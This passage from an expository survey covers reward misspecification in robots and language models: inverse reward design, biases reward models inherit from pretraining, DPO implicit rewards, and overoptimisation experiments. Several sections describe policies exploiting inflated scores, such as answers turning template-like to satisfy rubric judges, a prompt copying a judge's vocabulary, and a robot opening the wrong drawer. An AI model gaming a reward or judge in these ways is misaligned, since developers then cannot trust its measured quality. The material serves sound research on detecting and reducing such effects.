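The car crashed more often with the hidden penalty than with ReBound, even though the penalty might be expected to make it too careful. Honda and colleagues found that the network could not reproduce a value that falls to almost zero just before a wall. It smoothed out the drop, so its estimates were least accurate near the wall, where accuracy mattered most. ReBound's target has a shallower dip, which the network learned more easily.

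Without *reward centring*, the corrected target did no better than zero on any of the tracks (last row). Reward centring subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from the reward at each step, so the network doesn't have to learn a large constant shared by all the values. This is harmless here because the task never ends, so the subtraction shifts every value equally.

On a real track, the car averaged 2.0 metres per second with ReBound and 1.4 with the value after a collision set to zero, but the researchers trained each version only once. With a different learning algorithm, ReBound improved results on two of three simulated tracks and worsened them on the third. ReBound assumes that the car can always recover, so it would underestimate the damage from a collision that wrecks the car.

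### Features the designer left out

Many reward functions add up features of the world, each multiplied by a weight. A designer who tests a delivery robot on grass and dirt might give weights to grass, dirt and the target. If the robot later comes across lava, the reward function has no weight for it, which amounts to a weight of 0. The reward function then penalizes lava less than grass, so the robot drives into it.

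Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the robot treat the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that a designer tends to choose a reward function that leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(stated reward | true weights w) ∝ exp(β · E[true reward of the resulting behaviour])

The expectation is over the paths a robot would take in the training environment if it followed the stated reward, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing. *Inverse reward design* uses this formula to infer a probability distribution over the true weights.

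The training environment contains no lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero on every path. The stated reward is therefore equally likely whatever the true lava weight is, so the robot learns nothing about lava and keeps the full range of lava weights it started with.

Suppose the lava weights in this range are spread evenly from −1 to +1. The direct route crosses one lava cell, and the extra steps in a detour reduce the reward by 0.4. The average lava weight is 0, so a planner that uses the average takes the direct route, as it would with the stated reward. A risk-averse planner compares the worst cases, −1 for the lava and −0.4 for the detour, and takes the detour.

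Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in Lavaland, a grid world whose training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass and whose test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, inverse reward design with risk-averse planning reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that followed the stated reward often did not. The method also worked when the robot had no lava indicator and had to judge terrain from 50 raw measurements. It did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

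In another version, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during training, but lava registered as grass on one and as a target on the other. The training data were compatible with reward functions based on either sensor, much as CoinRun's training levels were compatible with either the coin or the end wall as the goal. The risk-averse robot went to a target that registered as a target on both sensors.

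### The reference point for the worst case

Worst-case planning also needs a zero point. Suppose a robot chooses between actions A and B, and its possible reward functions disagree about which is better. If the designer encodes the features so that all of B's are 0, B scores 0 under every reward function. A scores below 0 under at least one, so the robot chooses B. If the designer shifts the encoding to make A's features 0, the robot chooses A. The encoding is arbitrary, and under any single reward function the shift would not change which action scores higher.

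Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure rewards relative to a reference point. If this is the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay there when it is very uncertain. In their tests, the best reference point was the average of the features the robot would have encountered in training. They attribute this to the test maps being similar to the training maps, so that a familiar kind of path was usually available.

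The main drawback of this caution is that the robot avoids every unfamiliar feature, including good ones. It would go round a giant pot of gold just as it goes round lava, because the training maps contain no evidence about either. The robot cannot tell the two apart by planning more, so it needs information from another source.

### Evidence from the state of the world

People have usually lived in a robot's surroundings before it arrives, so what they have left intact is some evidence of what they want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a vase in the middle of a room. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people who don't care about the vase would have broken it by now, and a 5% chance that people who do care would have. If both attitudes were equally likely at first, an unbroken vase raises the probability that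 they care to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20), or 83%.

Their algorithm applies this reasoning to all the weights at once. For each set of weights θ, it adds up the probabilities of every past that could have led to the present state:

P(present state | θ) = Σ over possible pasts P(past, present state | θ)

It then finds the weights under which the present state is most probable and adds the resulting reward to the one the designer stated.

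In small grid worlds, the robot avoided the vase although the vase wasn't part of its stated reward. Seeing two apples in a basket was also enough for it to start picking apples with no stated reward at all. In another test, it saw that a toy train was still running and one of two batteries was missing, and inferred that it should put the remaining battery in the train. Methods that penalise every change to the surroundings also avoided the vase, but they left the apples on the trees and kept the train running only when the stated reward included that goal.

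An intact object is evidence only if somebody had a chance to break it. When a vase stood far from any route the previous occupant would have taken, the algorithm gave it a weight near zero and the robot walked into it. When the robot did not know where the occupant had started, it avoided the vase, because some possible routes passed the vase. Shah and colleagues give the more serious example of oxygen in the air, which people want but did not put there, so the algorithm would not infer that it matters. The algorithm also requires a known model of how the world changes and a handwritten list of features.

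### Asking about the missing features

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extends inverse reward design by also letting the robot ask a person questions. The robot collects a batch of new environments, and the person chooses which of several reward functions produces the best behavior in each. The robot plans for the worst case while it is still uncertain, and Liampas reports that it adapted quickly to features it had never encountered. Such a robot could learn to approach the gold, which a robot relying on caution alone would avoid.

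People have limited patience, so the choice of questions matters. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm that learns to carry a cup of coffee from a person's demonstrations. The person may keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. Earlier work by the same group detects such neglected features from variation in the demonstrations, and a language model identifies features that are probably irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple.

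The robot then starts with an average weight of 0 for both the neglected and the irrelevant features, but it is less certain about the neglected ones. For the apple, the distribution is concentrated near 0. For the distance to people, it is flat, so the person's later answers alone determine the weight. The robot shows the person two movements and asks which is better, choosing the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. These pairs mostly differ in the neglected features.

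In simulations, this method outperformed standard preference learning by 13.0% on average after five questions and by up to 30.8%. The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on. In a study with 12 people, the new starting distribution and these explanations each improved the learned reward, and they worked best together. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test what happens when the robot misidentifies them.

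In simulations with only one neglected feature, the explanations helped during the first few questions, but the learned reward then became worse. When people judge two movements only by their distance from a person, their answers do not show how much of that distance is worth giving up to keep the coffee away from the laptop. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instructions as the neglected feature becomes clearer. The robot can also ask only about features on its list, so its questions cannot correct the zero weight of a hazard missing from that list.

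## How reward models score answers nobody has compared

A reward model learns from human comparisons, without a handwritten list of features that a designer could check for gaps. Its score for an answer nobody has compared depends heavily on what the network learned about text before it saw any comparisons.

### What comparisons leave open

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B three times out of four. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on differences between scores, the best fit puts A's score ln 3, or about 1.1, above B's. If people also compare C with D, but never compare either of them with A or B, the data determine the gap between C and D but not whether C is better than A. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, point out that even in the best case, training recovers people's true rewards only up to a constant that can differ between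 prompts.

If the data contain only one comparison of two answers, they don't determine the gap between the answers' scores. The training loss keeps falling as the preferred answer's lead grows, so the size of the lead depends on the other examples and on when training stops.

An answer that appears in no comparison doesn't enter the loss at all. In a table, its score would keep its starting value. A reward model computes the score instead:

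r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers, or features, that the pretrained network produces from the prompt and the answer, and w holds the weights of the new final layer. One comparison changes w in proportion to

(1 − p) · [φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l)]

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one and p is the probability that the model already gave to this choice. If a feature has the same value in both answers, its weight doesn't change.

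Suppose one feature measures politeness and another measures how much an answer talks about friendship. If the compared answers differ in politeness but never in friendship, training sets the politeness weight and leaves the friendship weight at its initial value. An unrated answer that is all about friendship then gets a score that no human choice has influenced. The features start from the pretrained model, but training usually adjusts them along with the final weights, which makes the effect on other answers harder to predict.

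### "Love" and "Freedom"

Developers often build reward models from Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, two families of downloadable language models. In 2025, Brian Christian and colleagues at Oxford had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Across the ten models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how much their token rankings differed.

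In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured this difference with 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Scoring the whole vocabulary 54 times would have taken too much computation, so they scored words from lists compiled by psychologists. One list covers *agency*, the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills". Another covers *communion*, or relationships with others, with words such as "family" and "friends".

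On the question about the best thing, the six Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the question about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The effect sizes, in Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), were between 0.40 and 0.43, which Christian and colleagues call medium. If the ranks followed normal distributions, a d of 0.4 would mean that a random result from the higher group is above one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

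The difference also appeared among the highest scores, which matter most when a language model trains against a reward model. On average, the top ten tokens of the Gemma-based models included five communion words (about relationships) and no agency words (about achievement). Those of the Llama-based models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A second set of lists covers five moral themes. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the models that ranked the words higher under one question also did so under the other, so those scores may partly reflect a tendency to score those words highly regardless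 of the question.

The ten models come from only five developers, so they are not ten independent tests.

### Back to the pretrained models

If the reward models inherited these differences from the language models they were built on, those language models should show them too. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. They found the same pattern in both the pretrained models and the versions trained to follow instructions.

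They also turned the difference between two language models into a reward. The best policy under a KL penalty has a closed form, and solving it for the reward shows that any model π₂ can count as a trained version of another model π₁ with the reward

r(x, y) = c(x) + β · log[π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)]

In this formula, c(x) is a constant for each prompt and β sets the scale. The formula can give large rewards to tokens that both models almost never produce. If a nonsense token's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the logarithm is 6.9, while a rise from 10% to 50% gives 1.6. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the logarithm by the token's average probability under the two models. This reduces the nonsense token's score to almost 0, while the token that rose from 10% to 50% scores 0.48.

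By this measure, "Freedom" most distinguished Llama 3.2 3B from Gemma 2 2B, out of the more than 85,000 tokens they share. A formatting mark ranked last, and "Love" ranked second to last. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, and the measure ranked all ten at the top.

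The base model's biases can therefore enter training twice, through the reference policy and through the reward model. Suppose the reference policy gives "Freedom" twice the probability of "Love", and a reward model built from the same network scores "Freedom" half a point higher. If the KL penalty coefficient τ is 1, the optimal policy makes "Freedom" 3.3 times as likely as "Love".

### How many comparisons it takes

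The public reward models differed in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same comparisons and settings for both. With a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed until about a third of the way through training, but it never closed.

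Further runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The source of the comparisons mattered little, but the number did, and it took roughly 100,000 to reduce the gap substantially. A smaller gap means the two models agree more with each other, but not necessarily that either ranks the words as people would.

Two results suggest that 100,000 comparisons won't always be enough to close the gaps between reward models. First, a model based on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, ranked communion words even higher than the Gemma-based model did. Its gap from the other two models did not close with the largest dataset, and seemed to widen in the 77,000-comparison run. Second, Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another team trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly. However, that team's method deliberately preserves the network's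 ability to write text, which may also preserve its biases, so the result doesn't show what ordinary training on 630,000 comparisons would do.

All of these training runs used small models, and the researchers judged them by a single question. Testing one-word answers also limits the questions researchers can ask. A reward model that ranks "Freedom" above "Love" might not score a careful paragraph about freedom above one about love. The 2025 study also searched for longer high-scoring answers, up to nine tokens, and found similar themes, but reward models usually score much longer answers than that. Nobody has yet measured how much of the bias a language model picks up by training against one of these reward models.

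### Accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and answers

Most tests of reward models measure how often the model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred, so guessing gets 50%. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether the score depends on the prompt as it should. Each test item has four answers in different styles, and a language model writes a prompt to suit each one. For a question about armed robbery, a terse, formal answer is matched with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one with a request for an explanation that teenagers at a safety workshop could follow. Each answer should beat the others under its own prompt and lose to them under theirs, so a reward model that ignored the prompt would be right half the time.

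The table gives the percentage of correct choices for three reward models from the developer Skywork. The last row shows a model from 2024, and the other two rows show its successors.

| Reward model | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 73.1 | 67.7 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 70.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 71.5 | 68.0 |
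| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.9 | 63.5 | 61.9 | 66.4 | 64.7 |

The newer models do better, but they still choose the wrong answer about three times in ten. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested many of the same models on altered prompts and restyled answers. All ten kinds of alteration had statistically significant effects on both of the newer Skywork models, though significance does not show how large the effects were.

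*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a survey of reward models for reasoning tasks. Its authors conclude that many of these models, especially those that output only a score, become less reliable when the questions are harder than those in training or come from a new domain, or when the reasoning has an unfamiliar format.

These tests cover only the prompts and answers that somebody thought to include. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, instead search a large pool of unlabelled prompts for the cases where two reward models disagree most, and have a judge decide only those. This resembles the search for disagreements between reward functions in CoinRun. Their method uses few labels and finds failures that a fixed test set would miss, but it can't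 find an answer that both models overrate.

### Training on the mistakes

Developers can also train reward models on such failures. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) collected unfamiliar, low-quality answers that a reward model had scored highly. Their method, Adv-RM, adds about 1,000 of these to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer labeled as better.

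A language model trained against the improved reward model kept getting better for two to three times as many steps before its true quality fell, though its peak quality was only slightly higher. The reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose only from 83.29 to 83.99, despite the much larger gain in stability. A good score on familiar comparisons is therefore weak evidence of how a reward model treats unfamiliar answers.

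Bukharin and colleagues also measured whether two reward models, trained on the same comparisons in different orders, disagree more about poor answers. The correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.70 for the unfamiliar answers but only −0.05 for ordinary ones, where disagreement was almost useless as a warning. However, the researchers had selected the unfamiliar answers partly because the models disagreed about them, and they acknowledge that their method, Adv-RM, misses answers that every model overrates. Adv-RM takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training, and using many more than 1,000 of the selected answers made the results worse.

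### Rewards without a reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the closed form for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving this for the reward, with β as the price of moving away from the reference policy, gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

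The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. The remaining term, β · log(π/π_ref), is the *implicit reward*. DPO puts it into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model until the recorded choices become probable.

Every answer has an implicit reward, including those nobody has compared. Training starts at the reference policy, where π/π_ref is 1, so each answer's implicit reward starts at 0. The rewards of uncompared answers then change too, because the probabilities of all answers must add up to one. If the compared answers lose probability overall, the others must gain it.

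The loss allows this to happen. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, consider a preferred answer with a reference probability of 0.4 and a rejected one with 0.1. DPO can push its loss to the minimum by driving the rejected answer towards zero, whatever happens to the preferred one. Suppose training halves the preferred answer's probability and almost eliminates the rejected one, with β = 0.1:

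| Answer | Reference probability | After training | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| Rejected | 0.10 | 0.001 | −0.46 |
| All others together | 0.50 | 0.799 | +0.05 |

The preferred answer now leads the rejected one by 0.39, so the loss has improved. But as a group, the answers nobody compared have a higher implicit reward than the preferred answer.

Real training runs show the same kind of shift. Cho and colleagues found that the total probability of the compared answers fell while a language model trained with DPO. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in the small model Pythia-410M, both answers in a pair could become less likely even as the preferred one gained relative to the other. For this reason, *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that accurate predictions of human choices do not show that the model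 writes better answers. According to a theorem in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the lost probability can go to answers that people did not prefer, especially ones that were already likely.

### From 0.11 to 0.23

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, using a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible answers. Each prompt had one best answer, and the data compared only a few pairs. After DPO training, a small network gave one answer a probability of 0.23, up from 0.11 in the reference policy, although that answer was not the best and appeared in no comparison. The answer's implicit reward rose from 0 to 0.74β.

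A separate reward model trained on the same data also gave high scores to some answers missing from the data. But when Xu and colleagues trained a policy against it with PPO, the KL penalty kept those answers unlikely and the policy learned the best answers. PPO applies this penalty to answers the policy generates. DPO trains only on the answers in its dataset, so nothing directly keeps other answers unlikely.

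Xu and colleagues also give an extreme example with three answers. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. In the only comparison, the first answer beats the second. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the second answer has a probability of zero, however the remaining probability is divided between the other two. A policy that gives the first answer 0.1 and the third 0.9 therefore achieves the lowest loss.

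A proof by Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, seems to contradict this. They show that an answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero. In their analysis, one round of DPO training changes an answer's probability by

Δπ(y) = γ · π(y) · [w(y) − Σ w(y′) π(y′)]

Here γ sets the size of the update. The weight w(y) is positive for an answer that generally wins more often than the model predicts, negative for one that generally wins less often, and 0 for one that nobody compared. The change is proportional to π(y), so an answer with zero probability stays at zero.

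The two results are compatible because the three-answer example is about which policies have the lowest loss, while the proof is about which policies training can reach from the reference policy. Training could not reach the policy that gives 0.9 probability to the third answer. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that even a policy with the lowest loss gives zero probability to an answer the reference policy never produces, but only if that answer is in the data, and the third answer is not.

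The proof offers limited protection in practice. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so no real answer starts at exactly zero. In the toy problem, the answer whose probability rose to 0.23 started at 0.11.

The formula also doesn't distinguish between uncovered answers. They all have w = 0, so it predicts that their probabilities rise or fall by the same percentage. With a single comparison, it predicts that they rise if the rejected answer is currently more likely than the preferred one and fall otherwise. It also predicts that the preferred answer always gains probability, but in real training runs preferred answers often lose it. Ma and colleagues assume that an update for one answer leaves the raw scores of the others almost unchanged, which removes most of the generalisation that a shared network produces.

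The toy experiment includes a shared network, but a tiny one. It shows that the probability of an answer not covered by the data can double, but not how often this happens in a language model or how bad the answers that become more likely tend to be.

### When the guess is right

Shared features can also raise the probability of the right answer. Song and colleagues describe three answers with the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), each with a reference probability of one third. Suppose people compare only the first two and prefer the second. Training then raises the weight of the second feature and lowers that of the first. If this changes the answers' logits to 0, 1 and 2, their probabilities become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both compared answers lose probability to the third, which nobody has rated. The designer would want this if the third answer is the best, but not if people prefer a balance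 of the two features, and the comparison of the first two answers is consistent with both cases.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO has no performance guarantee if the reference policy doesn't cover every possible answer. A policy can match the true rewards almost perfectly on the covered answers and still put some probability on an answer the reference policy never gives, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Training against a separate reward model keeps the divergence below 2R/β if all scores lie between −R and R. This limit can be very loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it is 20, so an answer with a reference probability of two in a billion could become certain.

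Adding a KL penalty on the model's own answers brings DPO closer to the other method. In Song and colleagues' test with a summarising model of 1.4 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the KL divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 and raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred in a comparison from 42% to 46%.

### A length bias outside the data

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found an implicit reward that looked sound on the training data but was wrong elsewhere. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on two sets of human comparisons. The answers people preferred were slightly longer, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for rejected answers in the dialogue data, and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. After training, the model's answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data.

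The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the training answers, but length explained between 30% and 46% of its variance on the model's own answers. Checking the reward only on the training answers would have missed this length bias.

Part of this correlation may come from how the implicit reward is calculated. It is a sum over the answer's tokens, and in text that the trained model writes itself, each token adds a positive amount on average. If that amount is 0.005, an answer of 100 tokens gets 0.5 and one of 200 tokens gets 1, even if the extra text is no better. But the trained model does write longer answers, and Park and colleagues largely prevented this by adding a length term to the DPO loss. With this term, the implicit rewards of the model's own answers were still higher for longer ones.

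## Optimising against scores for unrated answers

Park and colleagues found length bias mainly in answers the trained model had written itself. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether they are good or the score is wrong.

Suppose the true quality of answers averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's errors average 0 too, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar answers and 3 for unfamiliar ones, and quality and errors are independent and normally distributed. About one familiar answer in 5,800 then scores 4 or more, compared with one unfamiliar answer in ten. A familiar answer that scores exactly 4 has an expected quality of 3.2, and an unfamiliar one only 0.4. A search for high scores therefore finds mostly unfamiliar answers, and nearly all of their score is error. If the highest scores belong to bad answers, pushing the score higher lowers true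 quality, an effect researchers call *overoptimisation*.

### Five answers

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A model can give five answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
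| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The scores are nearly right for the three common answers and far too high for the two rare ones. *Best-of-n selection* draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It returns c if at least one draw is c and none is d or e. With eight draws, this has probability 0.96⁸ − 0.80⁸, or 55%.

| Answers drawn | Average score | Average true reward | Share of c | Share of d | Share of e |
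|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.3085 | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 | 55% | 24% | 4% |
| 32 | 0.899 | 0.491 | 27% | 58% | 15% |
| 128 | 0.957 | 0.261 | 0.5% | 52% | 47% |
| 512 | 0.994 | 0.123 | 0% | 8% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With eight draws, the best answer, c, mostly replaces a and b, and the true reward more than doubles. Further draws mainly find d and then e. A developer who looked only at the score would keep increasing n, although by 128 draws the true reward has fallen below its starting value.

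The initial improvement depends on which answers have the wrong scores. In a second version of the example, the common but worthless answer a scores 0.90 and c scores 0.85. Drawing just two answers then lowers the true reward from 0.31 to 0.18. An equal error on every answer would do no harm, because it would leave the ranking unchanged.

Optimising the prompt can also exploit a score, without any change to the model. In a production system that Wahi describes, one prompt revision raised the pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt copied the automatic judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at finding defects did not improve.

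### Measurements with a second judge

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton were the first to measure overoptimisation systematically. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of people and trained other reward models on its labels. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) summarises their finding that, as the policy moved away from its starting point, the score used for training kept improving, while the gold score rose and then fell.

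The same curve appears when a written rubric replaces the reward model. In rubric-based training, a language model judges each answer against a list of criteria for that prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on a separate medical benchmark. Both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the answers.

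The training judge and the outside judge both gave the model's answers higher grades at first. The outside judge's grade peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's grade climbed to 72%. On science questions, the outside judge's grade fell about 22 points from its peak. A constant difference in strictness between the judges could not explain why one grade fell while the other rose. The outside judge might have become less accurate as the answers changed, but Yang and colleagues also found that the answers had become more uniform and template-like.

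Many criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across prompts, so one trick can earn reward on many of them. Yang and colleagues therefore leave out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step and score all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, dropping about half raised the outside grade from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical benchmark and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science one. The best grade reached during training hardly changed, and the science grade still fell by 16 points from its peak.

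### The wrong drawer

Overoptimisation can also go unnoticed because the true success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores a robot's performance from camera images and the instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's record of task completion instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6 points.

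Robometer separated successes from failures well overall, because most failures achieved little and scored low, but it barely distinguished the right drawer from the wrong one. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of an outcome with score r by exp(r/β) and then rescales. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores well compared with the outcomes it can replace.

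Suppose the robot opens nothing in 69% of attempts (score 0.1), the wrong drawer in 14% (score 0.6) and the right one in 17% (score 0.65). Optimising against these scores with β = 0.5 changes the shares to 44%, 24% and 32%. Wrong-drawer failures increase even though they score lower than successes, because both outcomes replace attempts that open nothing.

Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict the results of a second task, stacking a cube next to a decoy. They tested three arrangements and predicted that training would increase wrong stacks in only one. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two. The drawer result also held on a real robot arm. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on task completion.

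Their fix re-renders the images of each attempt before the reward model scores them, with every object the instruction does not mention in its original position, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looks like progress. With this reward, success in the simulated drawer task rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures also rose, by 1.9 points.

### The KL penalty as a default value

Most training against a reward model relies on a more general safeguard, the KL penalty. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, write the penalised objective as a sum over answers:

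Σ π(y | x) · [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

The bracket equals r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y | x) − β log π(y | x). The last term favours spreading probability over several answers. The middle term is fixed before training starts and is never positive, so it gives every answer a default value before the reward model scores it. The default value is −0.69β for an answer with a probability of one half under the reference policy, and −13.8β for an answer with a probability of one in a million.

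Adding this default to the scores in the five-answer example changes which answer ranks first:

| Answer | True reward | Score alone | Score plus default, β = 0.05 | Score plus default, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| c | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| d | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| e | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.47 |

At β = 0.1 the best answer ranks first, and the optimal policy averages a true reward of 0.62. At β = 0.05 the overrated d ranks first, and the average is 0.40. The highest average Wahi found along this path is 0.666, at β ≈ 0.16. In the second version of the example, where the reward model overrates the common answer a, the default makes the problem worse because it favours a over c.

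This default depends on how likely an answer is, regardless of how well people have tested it. A common answer that nobody has compared with another gets almost no penalty, while a rare answer that people have compared many times and always preferred gets a large one.

If the score's errors span a range of width M, a limit on the KL divergence does guarantee that the average overestimate grows by at most M · √(KL/2). But this bound can be loose. With eight draws in the first version of the example, it allows an increase of about 0.75, while the actual increase is 0.10. KL divergence is also a poor guide to which of two policies has the larger average overestimate. Wahi considers three equally likely answers, all worth 0, of which only the second has an inflated score, 1. Raising the first answer's probability to 70% produces a divergence of 0.28 and lowers the average overestimate from 0.33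 to 0.15. Raising the second's to 40% produces a divergence of only 0.013 but increases the overestimate to 0.40.

Wang and colleagues argue more broadly that the penalty limits how much damage a wrong score can do but "does not repair the proxy itself", since training still maximises the same wrong score over a smaller set of policies. They point out that some recent large training runs dropped the penalty and still worked. Those runs were on reasoning tasks where rules check the final answer, which leaves less room for inflated scores than a reward model does.

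### Replacing an uncertain reward with one number

To correct a score, a system needs some idea of how wrong that score might be. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives each answer a probability distribution p over possible rewards instead of a single score. From p, the paper derives one number, the *effective reward*, to use as the answer's score.

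For the cautious version, imagine an opponent who replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q but pays β times the KL divergence between them:

r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

The opponent's best choice is proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/β), which moves probability towards low rewards. For this Q, the logarithm of Q/p is −r/β − log E[exp(−r/β)], where E is the average under p. The opponent's payment, β · KL(Q ‖ p), is therefore −E_Q[r] − β log E[exp(−r/β)]. The two E_Q[r] terms cancel, leaving

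r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

The optimistic version treats an answer with reward r as a success with probability exp(r/β), after shifting the rewards so that the highest is 0. Since r is uncertain, the overall probability of success is the average, E[exp(r/β)]. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given success is proportional to π_ref · E[exp(r/β)]. The usual closed form, π_ref · exp(r̃/β), gives the same policy if

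r̃ = β log E[exp(r/β)]

Both versions therefore have the form ±β log E[exp(±r/β)]. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(tr) is exp(tμ + t²σ²/2). Setting t to 1/β or −1/β gives

r̃ = μ ± σ²/(2β)

Suppose people have compared answer A many times, so its estimated reward is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Nobody has compared answer B, whose estimate is 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. At β = 1:

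| Answer | Mean | Standard deviation | Cautious reward | Optimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 2.625 |

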